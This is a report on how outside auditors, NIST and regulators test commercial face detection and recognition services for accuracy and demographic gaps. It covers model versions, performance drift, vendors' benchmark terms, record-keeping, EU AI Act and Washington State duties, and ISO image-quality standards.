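When a user adds a face to a collection, a searchable set of face vectors, AWS returns the model version in a field called FaceModelVersion. According to AWS's *Managing face collections, faces, and users*, a new collection uses the most recent version of the face detection model. An auditor can therefore record the current version by creating a collection on the day of the test and adding one face. The detection command probably uses the same model, but AWS does not promise this.

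According to *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*, an answer on AWS's support forum, a collection created under version 4 keeps using version 4 unless the customer chooses to move the faces to a new collection. Moving them takes time and money because the customer has to submit every image again. Washington County's first upload took about three days to process.

This supports Buolamwini's point that replaced versions can remain in use. It also makes the version objection weaker for face searches than for gender classification, which doesn't depend on a stored collection. The difference between versions can be large. AWS states that version 1.0 stores only the 15 largest faces in an image, while later versions store up to 100. A customer with a version 1.0 collection would store at most half the faces in a photograph of 30 people.

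### Changes without notice

Commercial services change between tests. For *HAPI* (2022), Chen, Jin and colleagues sent the same images, recordings and texts to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others between 2020 and 2022, and collected about 1.76 million responses. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. An earlier study, *Did the Model Change?* (2021), compared accuracy in April 2020 and April 2021. Most differences were between 1 and 3 percentage points, but Google's accuracy on one set of spoken digits changed by more than 20 percentage points.

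The face services were among the most stable. Chen and colleagues tested how well Microsoft, Google and Face++ recognised emotions in four collections of faces, and accuracy changed in 4 of the 12 combinations of service and collection.

| Service and collection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on FER+ | 81.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Google on ExpW | 66.3% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Google on RAF-DB | 65.6% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
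| Face++ on RAF-DB | 61.2% | 61.8% | 61.2% |

A service's answers can change even when its total accuracy doesn't. Microsoft's accuracy on RAF-DB was 71.7% in all three years, yet about 3% of its answers differed between tests, so new errors must have roughly cancelled out the corrections. If the corrections were mostly on one group and the new errors on another, the accuracy gap between the groups would change while the total stayed the same. The study covered emotion recognition, so it doesn't show how often face detectors change.

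An update can also change the effect of a confidence threshold. Between 2020 and 2021, the confidence scores of Microsoft's speech service on the spoken digits rose by about 30%, while its accuracy fell slightly. A customer who trusted only answers above a fixed score would therefore have accepted many more answers after the update, even though the service was no more accurate. A vendor that recommends a threshold should specify the model version it applies to.

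### What an outsider can still test in 2026

Nobody can now repeat *Gender Shades* in full, because IBM and Microsoft have withdrawn the services it tested. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020. Microsoft stopped offering gender classification to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. AWS still offers gender classification, so auditors can still run the same test on its service.

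In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire age and gender estimation, but its current detection guide lists age as "limited", and Microsoft invites customers with a responsible use to email the company. It also keeps the retired features for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. To find out whether the old gaps persist in those features, an auditor would have to test the app.

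Microsoft retired these features for good reasons, citing the risk of stereotyping and the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are. But the withdrawal prevents outsiders from checking whether the improvement measured in 2018 and 2019 lasted.

Microsoft is also unclear about who can use face detection. It restricts the Face service to "managed customers and partners" in one part of its transparency note, but states in another that detection, attributes and redaction do not require registration. The restriction probably applies to recognition, because the notice containing it refers readers to a form for face recognition, and Microsoft promised in the 2022 announcement that detection would need no application. An auditor can check by creating an account and sending one image. Saving both passages would help if Microsoft later disputes the auditor's right to run the test.

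Facial recognition is harder to audit because independent testing is not among the listed purposes for which Microsoft approves applications. Those purposes include verifying a customer's identity, controlling access to a building and searching a media archive. An auditor might have to work with an approved customer, who could influence what the auditor tests or publishes.

AWS's terms allow published benchmarks if the publisher discloses everything needed to repeat them. Such disclosure would have addressed one of Wood's complaints in 2019, that AWS could not reproduce the follow-up's results. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared their photographs with the public or any company at that point, which also prevented vendors from tuning their models to the test. To let others repeat the test while limiting such tuning, an auditor could publish half of the images and keep the other half private,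 though AWS might not accept that as full disclosure. Terms differ between vendors and can change, so an auditor should read and save each vendor's clause on benchmarks before sending the first request.

### The auditor's record

Many of these disputes lasted because nobody had published a complete record of the test or of the vendor's advice at the time. For example, AWS said it had documented its 99% recommendation, while the ACLU pointed to sample code with a much lower setting. A copy of the developer guide saved on the morning of the test would have shown what AWS recommended there. The table lists what an auditor should keep.

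| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Dated copies of the guide, reference pages, FAQs and terms | What the vendor recommended, and which minimum face size it stated, before the test |
| Model name or version, date, time and server region of each request | Which version produced the result |
| The code and every setting, including unchanged defaults | Whether the test matches customers' use or the vendor's advice |
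| The complete response to each image, even an empty one | Which faces the service missed, and what the result would be at another threshold |
| The exact file sent, its dimensions and the hand-measured face size | Whether a face was below the stated minimum |

The exact file sent to the service matters because software may resize an image before sending it. The mobile code in the 2017 guest post resized photographs to a target of 1,500 × 1,500 pixels. If that reduced the width of a full-HD photograph from 1,920 to 1,500 pixels, a 44-pixel face would shrink to about 34 pixels. An auditor who had kept only the original would wrongly record the face as above Microsoft's 36-pixel minimum.

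If the service does not report a version, the auditor can detect a change by sending the same control images at the start and end of the test and comparing the answers. If an update changes 3% of answers, 100 control images have about a 95% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If it changes only 1%, the auditor needs about 300 images for the same chance. Comparing exact scores and box positions should reveal smaller changes, but the auditor first needs to send some images twice in a row to check that the service gives identical responses when nothing has changed.

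The auditor can also send the record to the vendor before publication, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their paper. A vendor that thinks the threshold is wrong can then object while the auditor still has time to rerun the test.

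## What do accredited testers and regulators see that the public does not?

The US standards institute NIST runs vendors' software on private photographs, and European regulators can legally demand the training data of some facial systems. The public can read NIST's results but would see little of what the regulators receive. When the vendor, rather than the laboratory, reports a test, as AWS does, the public sees only what the vendor chooses to repeat.

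| Examiner | Software | Training data | Test images | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Online service only | None | The auditor's own | Allowed, within the vendor's terms |
| iBeta, as reported by AWS | Form of access not stated | No sign of access | High-quality portraits, not public | AWS published two figures |
| NIST | Compiled software | Not requested | Private government photographs | All results, under the vendor's name |
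| Regulator under the EU AI Act | The system, and source code in limited cases | Full access, for high-risk systems | The vendor's own, on request | Limited by confidentiality rules |

### The laboratory test in AWS's service card

AWS reports that iBeta tested Rekognition's face matching on six groups of people, defined by skin tone and gender. At a similarity threshold of 95, the lowest true match rate in any group was 99.97185%, and the lowest true non-match rate was 99.99988%. In the group with the lowest true match rate, Rekognition therefore missed about 1 in 3,550 same-person pairs.

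No rate can exceed 100%, so these figures put the true match rates of any two groups within 0.03 percentage points of each other. That is good evidence against a large gap by skin tone or gender on these images at this threshold. AWS does not give the other groups' rates, so one group's rate of missed matches could still be many times another's. AWS also gives no results by age, and none at the default threshold of 80.

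The decimals in these rates suggest how large the test was. A true match rate of 99.97185% is consistent with one missed pair in about 3,550, two in about 7,100, and so on. If the test had only about 3,550 same-person pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would extend to about 0.16%, or 1 in 640. The non-match figure implies at least 800,000 different-person pairs in that group, but 1,266 people with one photograph each could produce that many.

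AWS describes iBeta as NIST-accredited. Accreditation concerns a laboratory's competence to run tests, so it does not mean that NIST tested Rekognition or approved the result.

The test provides little evidence about small faces, because AWS gives no face sizes for the clear, well-lit images used. AWS also doesn't say how many faces Rekognition failed to detect, or whether those failures counted as missed matches. The iBeta result applies to pictures like the clear selfies taken with a phone app. Elsewhere in the card, AWS says it expects a different error rate for a doorway camera that takes darker, blurrier pictures at lower resolution.

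iBeta's public letter about another Amazon product is more specific about what the laboratory tested. Borgstrom (2023), in *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter*, describes a test of Face Liveness, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. The letter names the product version, the phone, its operating system and the exact version of the software on Amazon's servers. It reports that no attack fooled the system, apparently in 750 attempts. For the rate at which the system rejected genuine users, it refers to a final report.

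Microsoft also cites testing by iBeta, but only for liveness detection, which is meant to stop people from fooling a service with photographs or masks. Passing such a test does not show that the service detects or matches faces equally well for everyone.

### How NIST tests face software

NIST runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which were once a single programme, the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025) states that the submission procedures stayed the same after the split.

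NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) sets out the terms for testing software that searches a database of faces. A vendor sends NIST a compiled software library, which NIST runs as a black box. NIST keeps the software confidential but publishes all results under the vendor's name. A vendor can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its software, so it can't hide a bad result by withdrawing.

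In the agreement, NIST does not ask vendors for training data. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that NIST does not train algorithms or supply images for training, because customers almost always use models as the vendor ships them. NIST therefore can't check whether a group has a high false match rate because the training data included too few images of that group.

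Vendors never receive the test images, and they can submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how quickly they can tune it to the test. Overlap between training and test images is therefore much less likely than with a public test set, but still possible.

NIST also avoids the kind of dispute over thresholds that followed the 2018 test on members of Congress. It sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same overall false match rate, rather than using the same score for every vendor. This is necessary because score scales differ between developers and often between versions, as NIST explains in slides updated in December 2025.

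The same threshold can produce very different false match rates for different groups. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports results for an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics at a threshold meant to give about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, a 15-fold difference.

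### Is it the software that customers use?

Readers of NIST's results usually cannot tell whether a vendor sells the software it submitted. NIST's agreement with vendors does not require a submission to be in commercial use. NIST also forbids the software from contacting any server, so it cannot test an online service directly. A cloud vendor has to package its model as a library that runs on NIST's computers.

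That library must also convert a 640 × 480 image into a template within 1.5 seconds on one processor core, according to *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023). A vendor might submit a slower, more accurate model than the one it sells, or it might have to simplify a model that normally runs on faster hardware.

The name of a submitted library does not show which version of the vendor's product, if any, uses it. Grother's slides, for example, link to results for "megvii_007". Numbering starts at 000 and rises by one with each library, so this is the eighth that Megvii sent for this kind of test, but the name does not identify a version of Face++.

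Some services are missing from NIST's tests. According to the campaign site Privacy SOS, Amazon did not submit Rekognition for NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences. Many smaller companies do take part. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a March 2026 update with first submissions from two companies and new submissions from half a dozen others.

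### Small and undetected faces in NIST's tests

NIST does not set a minimum face size. For mugshots and passport-style photographs, it aims to supply faces with 40 to 300 pixels between the eyes. In the examples from Microsoft and Google, the box around a face is 2 to 2.9 times as wide as the distance between the eyes. At those ratios, the smallest of NIST's faces would have boxes 80 to 116 pixels wide, so tests on these photographs provide little evidence about faces near Microsoft's 36-pixel limit. NIST also uses less controlled photographs, in which face size varies widely.

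*Peepers & Pixels* quotes a forensic standards body's advice that recognition systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Many of the faces that vendors say their services can detect would be too small to have that many.

NIST's recognition tests keep undetected faces in the results. When the software finds no face, it must still produce a template, which can be empty, and NIST passes that template to the matching step. A low score for a same-person pair then counts as a false non-match. NIST also reports how often the software fails to produce a usable template, so readers can see whether detection failures might contribute to a high false non-match rate.

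The age estimation tests report failures separately. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested prototypes on about 11 million government photographs and have since added more algorithms. The table shows results from the August 2025 edition for people aged 18 to 24.

| Developer | Photographs | Could not process | Average error in age |
|---|---|---|---|
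| Cognitec | Mugshots | 0.0% | 2.4 years |
| Cognitec | Border crossings | 0.1% | 3.1 years |
| Czech Technical University | Mugshots | 2.1% | 3.5 years |
| Czech Technical University | Border crossings | 0.2% | 3.3 years |

The Czech algorithm failed on about 7,800 mugshots, and its average error covers only the rest.

Neither programme measures face detection recall as a separate task. FATE currently covers age estimation, image quality, and the detection of blended photographs and spoofing attacks. NIST's results therefore can't confirm or refute a vendor's stated minimum for detection.

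A minimum face size may also help prevent false matches. Grother shows a 32 × 24 pixel image that received a high similarity score when compared with a 142 × 142 pixel image of a different person, and advises keeping such abnormal inputs out of the neural network. A vendor that lowers its minimum to improve recall could therefore cause more false matches. One example is not enough to estimate how often this happens, so an auditor of a recognition service should measure both false matches and missed faces at each face size.

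### Which facial systems the EU AI Act covers

The US Federal Trade Commission learned how many people were in IntelliVision's training data by investigating the company's advertising. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to prepare such information in advance, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk categories for facial systems.

| Use | High-risk? |
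|---|---|
| Finding faces in order to blur or count them | Not by itself |
| Confirming that a customer is the person on an identity card | No, if that is the only purpose |
| Identifying people at a distance without their active involvement | Yes, where lawful |
| Inferring sensitive or protected traits | Yes, where lawful |
| Recognising emotions | Yes, where lawful |
| Detecting or identifying people for border authorities | Yes, except for checking travel documents |

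Plain face detection is therefore usually outside the high-risk rules, but the entry on border control includes "detecting" people. Detection can also be one step in a high-risk system. A company that builds such a system has to document it as a whole, and the Act requires the company's suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information it needs. A detection vendor might therefore have to tell such a customer more than it tells the public.

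The status of gender and age classification is less clear. Annex III refers to "sensitive or protected" attributes, which could include both. But the Act's introductory text refers to the categories that EU data protection law treats as sensitive, such as ethnicity, religion and health, and neither sex nor age is among them.

### What the documents must contain, and who may read them

The Act requires two documents for each high-risk system. One of them, the technical documentation, is for regulators and, where the Act requires an outside assessment, for the body that carries it out. Where relevant, it must describe the training data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It must also cover the test data, the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups and, as appropriate, the specifications for input data. These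 details would answer many of the questions that Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave open about their training data.

Regulators can also demand the training, validation and test datasets themselves. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They must protect trade secrets. These provisions give an outside auditor no right to see the same material.

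The instructions for use are for the customer and must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for specific groups and "specifications for the input data, or any other relevant information" about the datasets. A minimum face size is an obvious input specification, but because of the word "or", a vendor might argue that it can state that size and leave out the training data.

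The public can read some of these instructions too. Under the Act, companies must register most high-risk systems in an EU database and include electronic instructions for use. But registrations for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, so an auditor would have less information about some of the most sensitive uses.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. If a postponement took legal effect, the duties may not yet bind a vendor in December 2026, so an auditor who wants to rely on them should check the current consolidated text. The original text also exempts systems that were on the market before the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public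 authorities must comply by August 2030. A long-established service could remain outside the rules for some time.

The EU and California require public summaries of training data, but the EU rule applies to general-purpose AI models and the California rule to generative AI, so neither covers an ordinary face detector.

### A right to test in Washington State

Since July 2021, a Washington State law has required state and local agencies that use facial recognition to make the vendor provide a programming interface, or another technical means, for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. If a test finds a material unfair difference that the vendor can reproduce, the vendor must develop a plan to reduce it.

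The law could help auditors examine services such as Microsoft's, which limits recognition to approved customers. But it gives them only query access, because vendors need not disclose proprietary data. The law covers identification, verification and persistent tracking, so it doesn't apply to services that only detect faces.

The agency must also publish a report before it starts using the system, naming the vendor and version, describing the system's capabilities and limitations, and giving information about false matches. A minimum face size would be a natural limitation to include, although the law doesn't specifically require it.

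### What technical standards would add

A minimum face size is more useful if readers know how to measure it. ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard for face image quality, covers the distance between the eyes, which doesn't depend on how tightly a box is drawn around the face. OFIQ, the standard's open-source reference software, corrects for a turned head by dividing the measured distance by the cosine of the angle. Eyes that appear 50 pixels apart on a head turned 30 degrees count as about 58 pixels apart.

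Image quality depends on more than size. NIST tests software that detects specific image defects, partly to support this standard. The tests cover resolution, exposure, motion blur, compression and pose as well as eye distance. A vendor could use these measures to state its minimum size for a sharp, evenly lit, frontal face and how much larger a blurred face should be. Quality scores cannot yet replace testing, though. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume* reports that such software is improving only gradually at predicting when recognition will fail.

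Another standard, ISO/IEC 24358, concerns cameras that check faces as they take pictures. NIST slides from 2020 list the standard's topics, including resolution, face detection and the distance between camera and subject. A camera with these functions could prompt someone to step closer before it sends an image that is too small, so the customer would not have to find that advice in a developer guide.

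ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers how to measure and report differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. The size of the reported difference depends on the measure used. NIST's demographics tables compare the worst group's error rate with the best group's, with the geometric mean and with the arithmetic mean. If three groups have false match rates of 1, 3 and 27 in 100,000, the worst rate is 27 times the best, 6.2 times the geometric mean and 2.6 times the arithmetic mean.

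A vendor could apply the same approach to its minimum face size by publishing each group's recall at that size. Suppose recall at 36 pixels is 90% for one group and 80% for another. The first group's recall is 1.125 times the second's, but the service misses faces in the second group twice as often. Publishing both recall figures and the number of faces tested would let readers calculate either ratio and judge how much of the gap could be due to chance.
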